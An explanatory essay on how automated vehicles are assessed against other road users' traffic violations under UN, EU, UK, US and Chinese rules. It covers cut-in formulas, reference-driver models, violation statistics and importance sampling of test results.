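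Neither Regulation 185 nor GTR 26 binds a manufacturer yet. The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation 185 to the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026 and gave them until the end of January 2027 to object. If more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it enters into force as soon as it counts as adopted, except in countries that have objected or have said they will not apply it yet. For GTR 26, members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start a national process for incorporating all or part of it, and a country that decides it cannot do so has to tell the forum why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

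Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that both regulations rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the negotiations, *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A developer does not pass either regulation by completing a list of manoeuvres. Auditors check the safety management system, which is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to find and deal with hazards from the first design to the last day of operation.

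Suppose the developer of the AV at the junction submits a safety case under these rules, and every simulated driver in it stops at red. The draft of GTR 26, as quoted by Sidley, requires among other things that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The developer could support that with a proof of the form R ⇒ S, because a driver who runs a red light would normally have caused the crash.

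When a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS must also aim to reduce its severity, no matter who is to blame. The draft's central principle, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), is that an ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver brakes for someone who runs a red light, but a developer whose tests contain no violations has no evidence that the AV would do the same.

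The rules also cover nominal situations, critical situations and failures but, as under the EU's definition, a developer could fill the critical category with bad weather and lost connections. An assessor therefore has good grounds for rejecting a file based on lawful traffic, but may not be able to point to a specific test that the AV has failed. Sidley notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests. For the junction, they would most obviously demand a track test in which a dummy car enters on red.

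### EU law: other people's errors are part of the job

EU Regulation 2022/1426 is more specific, and it already applies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 regulation's collision-avoidance rules only for automated valet parking. It also made unlimited production possible for vehicles with that feature. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to small series, with up to 1,500 registrations of each type per year.

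The most important wording is in the definition of operational safety. A manufacturer has to show that it has dealt with hazards that arise without any fault in the system, and the European Commission includes among these "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors by the vehicle occupants and other road users". A driver who misses a red light while looking at a phone has plainly made a foreseeable error.

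A manufacturer would have a weak defence if it argued that deliberate speeding is neither misuse nor an error, because the definition of unreasonable risk compares the overall risk to the AV's occupants and other road users with the risk from a manually driven vehicle in similar service. The overall risk includes crashes that somebody else caused. An AV that never causes a crash but is hit at junctions twice as often as a human-driven taxi could fail the comparison.

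The regulation also gives examples of events that the AV may meet and of suitable responses:

| Event | Suitable responses | Is the other road user breaking a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle encroaches on the AV's lane | Slow down, stop, shift within the lane, shift outside the lane | Usually |
| Vehicle in the next lane encroaches | Yield, slow down, stop | Usually |
| Vehicle cuts in | Yield, slow down, stop, follow | Sometimes |
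| Pedestrian crosses outside a crosswalk | Yield, slow down, stop | Depends on the country and the place |
| Cyclist crosses outside a crosswalk | Yield, slow down, stop | Depends on the country and the place |

The regulation lists these events under nominal scenarios, so the drafters regarded them as part of ordinary driving. The list does not include red-light running or speeding. That does not excuse a manufacturer from testing them, since it must also create scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations that the regulation does not describe. But an assessor who checks only the listed events would not notice if tests for red-light running were missing.

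The rule on assumptions is a stronger safeguard. To make a described scenario run in a simulator, the manufacturer has to choose numbers, such as the speed of an approaching car. It must support those choices with evidence, such as collected data, studies of real accidents or evaluations of realistic driving behaviour. For critical scenarios, the values should cover what is reasonably foreseeable, even if it goes beyond what databases already contain. A developer could not justify assuming that no car ever enters a junction on red, because accident data from any European city would include such cases.

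The manufacturer also has to meet two kinds of acceptance criteria. The AV must not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any single safety-relevant scenario. With only the overall criterion, a developer could offset poor responses to red-light runners with very good lane keeping. The scenario criterion prevents this, as long as the assessor treats red-light running as a separate scenario.

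### The cut-in rule, worked through

For some events the EU sets an actual pass mark. The clearest is for a cut-in, when another vehicle moves into the AV's lane a short distance ahead. The rule uses time to collision, which is the time until impact if both vehicles keep their current speeds. For an AV with seated and belted passengers, the threshold works out as:

`minimum time to collision = v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.1 s + 0.15 s`

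`v` is the speed difference between the AV and the slower vehicle in front. If the time to collision is above this value when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane, the AV must avoid a crash.

The formula comes from a stopping-distance calculation. The AV needs 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking and another 0.3 seconds to build up to full braking at 6 m/s². A steady build-up adds about as much distance as a delay half as long, which gives the 0.15 seconds. The AV therefore effectively closes in by `0.25 × v` before full braking, and then by `v² / 12` while it slows to the other vehicle's speed. Dividing the total distance by `v` gives the time in the formula.

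If a van travelling at 40 km/h pulls into the lane of an AV travelling at 100 km/h, the speed difference is 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s. The threshold is then 1.39 + 0.25 = 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 m. If the van leaves 30 m, the AV must not hit it, however illegal the manoeuvre was and whoever had priority.

| Speed difference | Seated and belted passengers | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
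| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

The right-hand column is for vehicles such as shuttle buses. It is based on the assumption that they will brake at no more than 2.4 m/s² in a cut-in, because harder braking would throw people off their feet. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the shuttle has to avoid the crash only if the gap is at least 60 m. An assessor comparing two AVs that both meet the cut-in rule should check which column applied to each.

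The AV also has to comply with the rule only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the cut-in. A motorcycle that shoots out from between two lorries may not be visible for that long. In that case the AV still has a general duty to brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions, but no formula sets the pass mark.

Below the threshold, the AV may stop trying to avoid the crash and try to reduce the harm instead, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. For example, braking hard in a straight line may be better than a swerve that might fail.

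A separate rule requires the AV to avoid hitting a vehicle already in front, even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, provided that nobody has cut in. This is stricter than the RSS example with `B` set to 6 m/s². If the car in front can brake at 8 m/s², the 21 m gap that satisfies the model does not guarantee compliance with EU law.

Neither rule covers a driver who cuts in and immediately brakes hard. The rule for the vehicle in front excludes cut-ins, and the cut-in formula assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed. Aggressive drivers cut in and brake on purpose, and anxious drivers do it when they see a queue. A developer should include this manoeuvre among the additional scenarios.

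The regulation handles speeding better than its list of events suggests. When the AV turns across or into traffic that has priority, it must leave enough time for an approaching driver to react within 1.5 seconds and brake at no more than 3 m/s². The calculation uses the approaching car's speed, not the speed limit, so the required gap is 3.8 seconds at 50 km/h and 4.7 seconds at 70 km/h. An AV that assumes the faster car is obeying a 50 km/h limit could break this rule. Tests at lawful speeds miss this fault, as with Apollo at the yield sign.

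### Pedestrians and cyclists

The pedestrian rules also apply regardless of fault. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the AV must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h, if nothing blocks the view. This applies during any manoeuvre. The rules make no exception for people who cross against a red signal or away from a crosswalk.

The 5 km/h limit is a brisk walking pace, but someone running for a bus may move at 12 km/h. If the AV can still avoid that person, it has to try. If it can't, the manufacturer may choose a strategy that only reduces the harm, again only if the manufacturer can show a safety benefit. Developers therefore have a clear pass mark for people who walk out against the signal but not for those who run.

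When a parked van or another obstacle hides the pedestrian, the AV must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. An AV travelling at 50 km/h could therefore hit a child at 30 km/h and still meet this requirement. Slowing by that much removes about 64% of the AV's kinetic energy, because energy depends on the square of the speed. The regulation separately requires anticipatory behaviour around hidden pedestrians, so an assessor can also ask why the AV was driving past parked vans at 50 km/h.

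The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the draft regulation because its compliance tests focused mainly on other vehicles, although the rules would apply in cities. A requirement is worth less if nobody tests it. Simulation can help with scenarios that are hard to stage, subject to a credibility assessment, but the regulation does not accept it as a substitute for the physical tests it prescribes. For requirements those tests don't cover, the authority relies on the manufacturer's documents, spot checks and any further tests it chooses to order. It can order a test in which a pedestrian steps out against a red signal, and should do so for any AV that will operate in a city.

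### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorised vehicle to travel autonomously "safely and legally". Under the Act, the government must prepare a statement of safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Evidence from lawful traffic cannot establish that a vehicle meets this standard, for the same reason as under the UN rules. The government plans to have the full authorisation scheme in place in the second half of 2027. How much evidence a developer needs on violations by other road users will depend largely on the principles and the regulations made under the Act.

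The United States is the exception because no federal standard specifies how well an ADS must drive. A manufacturer can therefore rely on tests in lawful traffic without breaking a certification rule. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, points out that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does require companies to report certain crashes. If an AV repeatedly fails to brake for red-light runners, the agency may find an unreasonable risk and seek a recall, but people may already have been hurt.

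This is unlikely to change soon. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not turn the UN text into federal regulations. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, behavioural competencies and validation methods (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Comments are due by 31 July 2027, and the updated guidance would still be voluntary. A developer who plans to sell in both markets would do better to prepare the evidence for the EU and use it in the United States too.

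According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that her country's regulation builds on the draft of GTR 26 and adds further and more detailed provisions. If the final text keeps to that plan, a developer can expect Chinese authorities to ask at least the same questions about critical situations and allow less freedom in how to answer them, so the UN safety case alone would not be enough preparation.

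### What a competent and careful driver could have avoided

No AV can avoid every crash that someone else causes, so an assessor needs a way to separate the crashes the AV should have prevented from those it could not. Several regimes do this by comparing the AV with a competent and careful driver.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways and similar roads. An annex contains two computer models of a competent and careful driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable. The models cover three situations: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle in front brakes.

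The first model has fixed reaction times. In a cut-in, the driver starts to assess the risk once the other vehicle has moved 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The assessment takes 0.4 seconds, and another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts. Deceleration then rises to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², over 0.6 seconds.

If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the model driver closes in by 11.5 m before braking starts, about 3 m more because braking force takes time to build up, and 6.6 m under full braking, for a total of about 21 m. If the gap is shorter than that when the model driver begins to assess the risk, the model driver crashes and the assessor can class the crash as unpreventable. An AV does not fail for crashing in the same situation.

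This model either brakes fully or does nothing, whereas good drivers often ease off before a situation becomes dangerous. The second model, the fuzzy safety model, tries to capture this. It calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score rises as the gap shrinks from comfortable to unsafe, and the critical score rises once gentle braking would no longer be enough. The driver's braking is then:

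- `proactive score × comfortable braking`, while the critical score is 0;
- `comfortable braking + critical score × (maximum braking − comfortable braking)`, once it is above 0.

If, for example, comfortable braking is 4 m/s² and maximum braking is 6 m/s², a proactive score of 0.5 gives 2 m/s², roughly how hard a driver brakes on seeing a van drift towards the lane. A critical score of 0.5 gives 5 m/s². This driver starts slowing earlier, so some crashes that the first model treats as unpreventable count as preventable.

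The choice of model can therefore decide whether an AV passes, and neither model reliably represents a good driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both in simulations of 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in and the human driver avoided a collision. One model generally braked later than the humans had and crashed in three cases. The other generally braked much earlier than the humans, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements.

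A benchmark model that crashes where ordinary people did not is too lenient, because it excuses an AV for a crash that a real driver avoided. The overcautious model is too strict and could fail an AV that drives as well as a good human. The sample contains only near-crashes, so it can't show how the models compare with people in situations where people did crash. Still, three crashes in 38 are reason enough for an assessor not to accept "the reference driver would also have crashed" without seeing how that driver was modelled.

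Waymo, the robotaxi company, built a different reference driver called NIEON, which models a human driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its response time varies because people respond sooner to a car that suddenly swerves than to one that gradually fails to slow down. In a 2022 study, Waymo placed this model and its own ADS in a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes, in the role of the driver who had to respond to somebody else's action. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the ADS avoided 75%.

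Those figures come from the company's own simulations, and with so few crashes the difference could depend on one or two cases. But this is the right kind of comparison for violation encounters. An always-attentive driver is also a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone. If even an always-attentive driver would have crashed in more than a third of the cases, it would be unreasonable for a test to count every one of them as a failure of the AV.

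None of this provides an official pass mark for the junction. Regulation 157 has no model for cross traffic, and a standard based on its human reaction times can be far lower than what a machine can achieve. In the earlier example, an AV approaches a green light at 54 km/h and detects a red-light runner who will reach its path in 1.3 seconds. If the AV is 20 m away, it can stop because it reacts within 0.2 seconds. A driver who needs 1.15 seconds to react will travel 17 m before braking and almost certainly crash.

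Comparison with that driver would excuse an AV that failed to brake at all, even though it had room to stop. The EU's cut-in formula avoids this problem by using a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, which no human can match. For red-light runners, a developer should report whether the AV did as well as an attentive human and whether it used the stopping ability it had. Failing the second test points to a software fault even if the AV passes the first.

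### When the AV has to break a rule itself

Sometimes an AV can avoid a driver who is breaking the law only by breaking it too. Suppose an AV and an oncoming car are both travelling at 50 km/h on a narrow street. The other driver drifts 1.2 m into the AV's lane when the two are 60 m apart, which leaves about 2.2 seconds before they meet. The lane is 3.25 m wide and the AV is 2 m wide, so it has just over 0.6 m on each side.

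If the other car keeps coming and the AV only brakes, the AV would still be hit, though it would be nearly stationary by then. To leave a gap of 30 cm, the AV has to move almost 0.9 m away from the other car, which puts its wheels over a solid line and about 25 cm into an empty cycle lane. The movement is gentle enough for any passenger car.

A test that scores only compliance with traffic rules would wrongly rank an AV that brakes in its lane and is hit head-on above one that crosses the line and protects everyone, because only the second breaks a rule. This problem seldom shows up in tests that assume lawful traffic, because an AV rarely has a good reason to break a rule when everyone else obeys them.

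EU law requires the ADS to comply with the traffic rules of the country, but it also requires evasive steering where appropriate and lists "shift outside lane" as one response to an encroaching oncoming vehicle. The UK Act treats a vehicle as travelling legally if the risk of its committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so that risk need not be zero.

Collenette and colleagues suggested formally proving that the AV never ignores a legal "must". If the encoded rule has no exception for emergencies, such a proof would guarantee that the AV stays in its lane even when it is about to be hit.

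Developers could abuse the exception by describing any convenient infraction as necessary. An assessor can check such a claim by rerunning the scenario with the AV limited to lawful responses. If braking or moving within the lane avoids the crash, crossing the line was not necessary. If no lawful response works, the assessor should look at whom the manoeuvre endangered. If a cyclist had been in the cycle lane, the same swerve might have killed someone who had done nothing wrong. EU law forbids prioritising the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside it.

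The recorded data can help after a real incident. An ADS approved in the EU has to log the start of an emergency operation and any intentional lane crossing in the 30 seconds before it, with the reason where appropriate. If the log shows the AV crossed the line ten seconds before the other car began to drift, the developer can't claim the crossing was an evasive manoeuvre.

A fair scoring sheet for violation encounters therefore needs separate entries for collisions, infractions and the danger to third parties. Combining them into one score would bring the problem back, because good driving elsewhere could then offset a collision.

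### The objection that the UN standard can't be measured

In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports accepts the competent and careful driver as a general idea but says it needs objective criteria, so that manufacturers know what to certify and regulators have something to check if doubts arise later. Consumer Reports also warns that, without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides that its vehicle is safe enough.

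Sidley confirms that the draft of GTR 26 sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements, whereas US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. An assessor cannot apply a pass mark consistently if the regulation does not specify how to assess the underlying requirement.

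The countries drafting the rules are preparing a guidance and interpretation document that covers this point. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the proposed wording, which treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers should explain how they define that driver and apply the definition, taking account of national differences. They may use a reference driver, as Regulation 157 and Waymo do, a behaviour-based approach, or both, and the guidance does not rank one approach above another. If they use data on real drivers, they should select, process and interpret it appropriately.

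There are good reasons for this flexibility. Drivers in Oslo and Jakarta face different traffic, so a single global number would be wrong in many places. A fixed list of tests would also encourage developers to tune the AV to those tests, and a benchmark can enter the law before anyone has properly compared it with real drivers, as the models in Regulation 157 did.

Under the proposed guidance, manufacturers could explain their methods and still hold their vehicles to different standards. One could use a reference driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds, and another could use one who takes 1.5 seconds. At 54 km/h, the slower driver travels about 10 m further before braking, so the second manufacturer could excuse crashes with red-light runners that the first would have to count as failures. The guidance makes this difference visible to an assessor, much as IEEE 2846 does for assumptions about other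 road users, but it leaves the decision to the assessor.

The timing is also awkward, because Regulation 185 could enter into force about six weeks before the forum adopts the guidance. That adoption may come in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A second phase of work on both regulations is due to produce draft amendments by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

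Until the rules become more precise, an assessor can ask for the reference driver's reaction time, braking force and field of view, and the data behind them, before the tests begin. The assessor can then ask the manufacturer to repeat the violation tests with a reference driver who reacts faster. If reacting 0.3 seconds sooner makes many "unpreventable" crashes preventable, the safety case depends on the assumed reaction time, and the manufacturer needs better evidence for it.

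## Measure rule-breaking and work out what lawful tests leave unknown

A developer has to find out how often foreseeable violations happen before claiming that an AV copes with them. Official statistics are a good start, but few measure how many violations the AV encounters per mile it drives, which a safety case needs. Traffic counters record speeding cars, surveys count people who admit to breaking a rule, and crash reports cover only violations that led to a crash.

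### Speeding and close following

Automatic counters provide the most reliable figures on speeding. For the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), 78 of them recorded 598 million vehicles during 2024. The results for cars were:

| Road | Over the limit | Over by more than 10 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph roads (England only) | 76% | 10% |
| 30 mph roads | 43% | 4% |
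| Single carriageways, 60 mph | 9% | 1% |
| Motorways, 70 mph | 44% | 7% |

The department chose places where drivers can pick their own speed, away from junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras, so it expects speeding across the whole network to be lower. The 20 mph figures are the least representative because the counters tend to be on through routes, whereas most 20 mph roads are quiet residential streets. On 30 mph roads, 42% of cars were speeding by day and 56% at night, so a robotaxi that works late will meet a higher share of speeding cars.

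Speeding also varies a lot between countries. Van den Berghe and Stelling (2025), in *Trendline 2022-2025*, compiled measurements from across Europe for a project co-funded by the EU. On urban roads with a 50 km/h limit, the share of cars within the limit on weekdays ranged from 23% in Poland to 76% in Portugal. In Poland, about 15% of cars went faster than 71 km/h, so a safety claim that holds only if no car exceeds 60 km/h would be of little use there.

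In SUMO's default traffic, about 15% of drivers aim for more than 55 km/h on a 50 km/h street. That is too much speeding for Portugal and far too little for Poland, so a tester should replace the default with local measurements.

The Department for Transport measured the time between vehicles in the left lane of motorways in England and Wales and found that a quarter of cars were less than two seconds behind the vehicle in front. The figure leaves out the overtaking lanes, where gaps may well be shorter. The Highway Code says drivers "should" keep a two-second gap, so a shorter one isn't automatically an offence.

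*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) scored drivers in recorded traffic on how far they violated a safe-distance rule, using 14.3 million data points. Just over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly, and most of the others broke it only slightly. The study did not correct errors specific to the dataset, so some of the worst scores may come from faulty position data.

### Phones and alcohol

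Estimates of phone use depend heavily on the method. NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* (2026) reports that roadside observers found 4.5% of US drivers handling a device and 1.9% holding a phone to their ear. The observers watched only drivers stopped at a stop sign or traffic light between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. Some people probably pick up their phone only when they stop, which would make the figures too high for moving traffic, but observers can also miss a phone in someone's lap.

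Estimates of phone use are much higher in surveys and much lower in crash reports. In European pilot surveys, over 30% of drivers admitted to using a handheld phone at the wheel, according to Van den Berghe and Stelling, while roadside observers in most countries saw fewer than 10% doing so. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* counts 437 deaths in crashes that involved a driver using a cellphone, about 1% of the 39,254 US road deaths in IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*. Police can only report phone use they find out about, so the true number is probably higher.

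These figures are compatible because an observer estimates how many drivers are using a phone at a given moment, while a survey counts everyone who has done it at least once over a longer period. The difference is even larger for drink-driving. In a German survey about individual trips, 0.4% of drivers were over the alcohol limit. In an Austrian survey, 12% of drivers said they had driven over the limit at least once in the past 30 days.

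This does not mean that drink-driving is 30 times as common in Austria. Someone who drives over the limit on one of 60 trips in a month counts as a drink-driver in a 30-day survey, even though the other 59 trips were legal. A developer needs the figure per trip, because it is closer to the chance that a driver near the AV is drunk. Random breath tests are better still, since they don't rely on honest answers.

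Developers should classify violation encounters by what the other vehicle does, such as drifting, braking late or running a red light, because that is what an AV responds to. Data on alcohol and phone use can help explain why the behaviour happens, but even a perfect figure for drink-driving would not show how often an AV encounters it. Adding up statistics on alcohol, phone use and red-light running could also count one encounter three times, if a drunk driver runs a red light while looking at a phone.

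### Red lights, wrong-way driving and pedestrians

Red-light running is common enough to measure by watching junctions. *Red light running*, Hu's summary for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), cites a 1999 study of five busy junctions in Virginia, where a driver ran the light every 20 minutes on average. A 2003 analysis of 19 junctions in four states found 3.2 violations per hour per junction. Both studies are old and covered junctions without red-light cameras. In the more recent European pilots, the share of drivers who ran the light ranged from under 2% at some sites to over 10% at others.

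Most of these violations are probably harmless, because they tend to happen just after the light changes, when cross traffic has barely started to move. *Severity analysis of red-light–running behavior at signalized intersections* therefore separates drivers who enter within three seconds of red from those who enter three to ten seconds after it. A single rate for "red-light running" does not distinguish the two groups, even though a driver who enters six seconds late can meet cross traffic at full speed.

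Crash reports show the harm but not the number of harmless violations. Hu reports that 1,086 people died in US crashes involving red-light running in 2023, and that half were pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles hit by the red-light runner. For the same year, Michigan Traffic Crash Facts' *Red Light* counted 6,270 such crashes in Michigan, of which 26 were fatal and more than half caused only property damage. The Michigan count includes a crash only if the report cites a driver for disregarding the signal, so it may miss cases in which both drivers insisted their light was green.

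Wrong-way driving is much rarer than red-light running but far deadlier each time it happens. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Fatal Wrong-Way Crashes on Divided Highways, United States, 2014–2023* (2026) counted 520 fatal crashes in 2023, with 699 deaths. That is almost two-thirds as many deaths as from red-light running, which happens several times an hour at a single busy junction. About 70% of the wrong-way drivers had a blood alcohol level above 0.08%, a figure that includes estimates for untested drivers. The crash count excludes vehicles that crossed the median just before the crash.

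The foundation's figures come from a database of fatal crashes, so they don't measure how often people drive the wrong way without a fatal crash. They can still help a developer choose an ODD. About 81% of the wrong-way drivers crashed in the dark, so an AV that uses divided highways only in daylight would avoid the conditions in which most of these crashes happen.

Pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks are the largest gap in these statistics. The European pilots watched people at marked crossings, so they missed everyone who crossed elsewhere. The law also differs between countries, so a national count of offences would not show how often people step into the road. A developer would do better to film whole streets in the ODD and count everyone who crosses, legally or not.

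The pilots did reveal another risk at zebra crossings. At some sites only 20–30% of drivers yielded to pedestrians, so an AV that stops, as the law requires, may surprise the driver behind it.

### Recordings from cars and drones

Developers can also look for violations in recorded traffic. Cars with sensors collect long recordings, but sensor errors can look like bad driving. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, compared three datasets recorded from cars with one recorded by drones. In Argoverse 2, one of the car datasets, almost 12% of the tracked road users seemed to speed up or slow down at more than 6 m/s², which is close to emergency braking, compared with 0.00% in the drone footage. Lyft, another car dataset, contained speeds of nearly 100 m/s (360 km/h).

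The counting method can also mislead. Kurenkov and colleagues treated any speed above 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, as critical, whatever the local limit. A car legally doing 60 km/h on a faster road would count as a violation, while one doing 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone would not.

Drones can see road users who would be hidden from a car, but the drone dataset covers only 66 hours, compared with 1,118 for the Lyft dataset. Sixty-six hours could include many drivers running red lights but would be very unlikely to include anyone driving the wrong way along a motorway.

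Labelling errors can greatly distort estimates of rule-breaking. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of short recordings from Waymo's cars, at least one vehicle seemed to run a red light in 15.7% of the nine-second scenarios with traffic signals when the original labels were used. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) describes a method that uses the movement of traffic to fill in missing signal colours and correct wrong ones. These corrections reduced the share to 2.9%.

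Even the lower figure, 2.9%, could be too high or too low. If the scenarios were a random sample, it would correspond to roughly 12 violations per hour at a junction, about four times the rate in the older US studies. Some labels may still be wrong, or the recordings may not be typical. But the correction could also hide real violations, because the method treats cars crossing the stop line at speed as a sign that their light is green. The researchers found that it was right more than 96% of the time in SUMO, but SUMO's drivers stop at red by default, so that test may not have included the cases where the method is most likely to fail.

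### What "94% of crashes are due to human error" measures

In an NHTSA survey of US crashes between 2005 and 2007, investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. They assigned that reason to a driver in about 94% of crashes. This did not mean that the driver was at fault or that nothing else contributed, although people often quote the figure as if it showed how badly humans drive.

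The figure doesn't measure violations. Many errors, such as misjudging the grip on a wet bend, break no specific rule. Most violations don't lead to a crash, so a survey of crashes doesn't record them. For example, 43% of cars in free-flowing traffic on British 30 mph roads are speeding, and nearly all of them arrive safely.

The 94% also includes crashes in which a driver crashed alone and no other road user had to respond, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often an AV will encounter a violation or how often it will crash when it does. The figure also doesn't show that AVs would prevent 94% of crashes, since they can make errors too.

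### The two parts of the crash rate

An AV's crash rate has a lawful part and a violation part:

`crashes per mile = crashes per mile in lawful traffic + (violation encounters per mile × probability of a crash in each)`

Tests in lawful traffic provide evidence only about an AV's crash risk in lawful traffic. Suppose two AVs never crash in lawful traffic, and each encounters a traffic violation once every 500 miles. One crashes in 1 of every 10,000 of these encounters, or once per 5 million miles. The other crashes in 1 of every 100, or once per 50,000 miles.

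Both of these AVs would finish a billion simulated miles of lawful traffic without a crash, so the test would not show which is safer. On real roads, a billion miles would include two million violation encounters, in which the better AV would crash about 200 times and the worse one about 20,000 times.

A much smaller test, made up of 300 realistic encounters with people who break the rules, would probably distinguish the two AVs. The worse one would crash about three times on average, and the better one would most likely not crash at all.

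The encounter rate of one per 500 miles is only an illustration, and published statistics rarely give the real rate directly. For red-light running, a developer could estimate it from the figure of 3.2 violations per hour at each junction. If an AV takes three seconds to cross and violations are spread evenly over time, about 1 crossing in 375 coincides with a violation. With two such junctions per mile, the AV would encounter a violation about every 190 miles.

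But many of those drivers enter just after their light changes, or don't cross the AV's path. If only one in 20 forces the AV to respond, the rate drops to one per 3,750 miles. The one in 20 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it, so the developer should measure it at junctions in the ODD. The rate may also change once AVs are common, because people adapt to them.

A safety case should calculate the violation part separately for each type of encounter and then add the results. The next table shows why. Its figures are illustrative, except for the share of fatal red-light crashes, which is close to Michigan's.

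| The AV meets | One encounter per | Chance of a crash | One crash per | Share of crashes that are fatal | One fatal crash per |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speeding car at a junction | 100 miles | 1 in 1 million | 100 million miles | 1% | 10 billion miles |
| A red-light runner | 10,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 1 million miles | 0.4% | 250 million miles |
| A wrong-way driver | 10 million miles | 1 in 2 | 20 million miles | 50% | 40 million miles |

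In this example, speeding cars account for 99% of the encounters but only about 1% of the crashes. Red-light runners cause most of the crashes, and wrong-way drivers cause most of the fatal ones. A developer who added only the most common violation to the tests would still learn almost nothing about the AV's main risks.

### When reweighting test results works

Developers often test dangerous situations far more frequently than they occur on the road. They can then correct for this with importance sampling, a statistical method that gives each test result a weight:

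`estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ · r(xᵢ) / t(xᵢ)`

Here `n` is the number of tests and `xᵢ` is the scenario in test `i`. `cᵢ` is 1 if that test ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. `r(x)` is how often scenario `x` occurs on the road, and `t(x)` is how often it occurs in the tests. For each crash, the developer divides how often its scenario occurs on the road by how often it occurs in the tests, then adds up these ratios and divides the total by the number of tests.

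Suppose a driver runs the red light in 1 of every 10,000 crossings on the road, but in 1 of every 10 in the tests. Each test crash with a red-light runner gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If the developer runs 1,000 tests, about 100 include a red-light runner. If the AV crashes in two of those and in none of the others, the estimated crash rate is 2 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one crash per 500,000 crossings.

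If the developer now removes the red-light runners, all 1,000 tests end without a crash and the estimate falls to zero, even though the AV hasn't improved. A million more of these tests would leave it at zero. A scenario that never occurs in the tests has `t(x) = 0`, so calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. That error never appears, because weights are calculated only for scenarios that occur in the tests.

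Reweighting therefore works only if every situation that could cause a crash on the road has some chance of appearing in the tests:

`t(x) > 0 wherever r(x) × (probability of a crash in x) > 0`

Tests in lawful traffic do not meet this condition for any dangerous violation. However many lawful miles the developer simulates, the estimate leaves out all of the crash rate that comes from violations.

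A test suite can also meet the condition and still give an unreliable estimate. If red-light runners appear in only one of every million simulated crossings, a run of 100,000 crossings will probably contain none. If one does appear and the AV hits it, that crash gets a weight of 100 and dominates the result. To get a stable estimate, a developer needs to test the dangerous scenarios often.

The condition also applies to every dangerous version of a violation. A suite in which red-light runners always enter within one second of red, at 30 km/h, provides no evidence about a driver who enters six seconds after red at 70 km/h. An assessor should ask for the range of speeds, delays and starting positions tested, and check whether it matches the ODD.

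Finally, the weights depend on how accurate the data on real traffic are. A developer who took the rate of red-light running from Waymo's original labels would weight those crashes more than five times as heavily as one who used the corrected labels. Giving the estimate as a range, based on low and high figures for each violation, would show this uncertainty.

### Why failing lawful tests matters more than passing them

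The violation part of the crash rate can't be negative, so the total is at least as high as the lawful part. Suppose an authority accepts no more than one crash per million miles, and reliable tests show that an AV crashes once per 200,000 miles in lawful traffic. The authority can refuse approval without data on red-light runners, because crashes involving them could only raise the total.

Failing in lawful traffic is enough reason to refuse approval, but granting it takes more evidence than a pass. An AV that crashes only once per 100 million miles in lawful traffic might still crash once per 50,000 miles overall.

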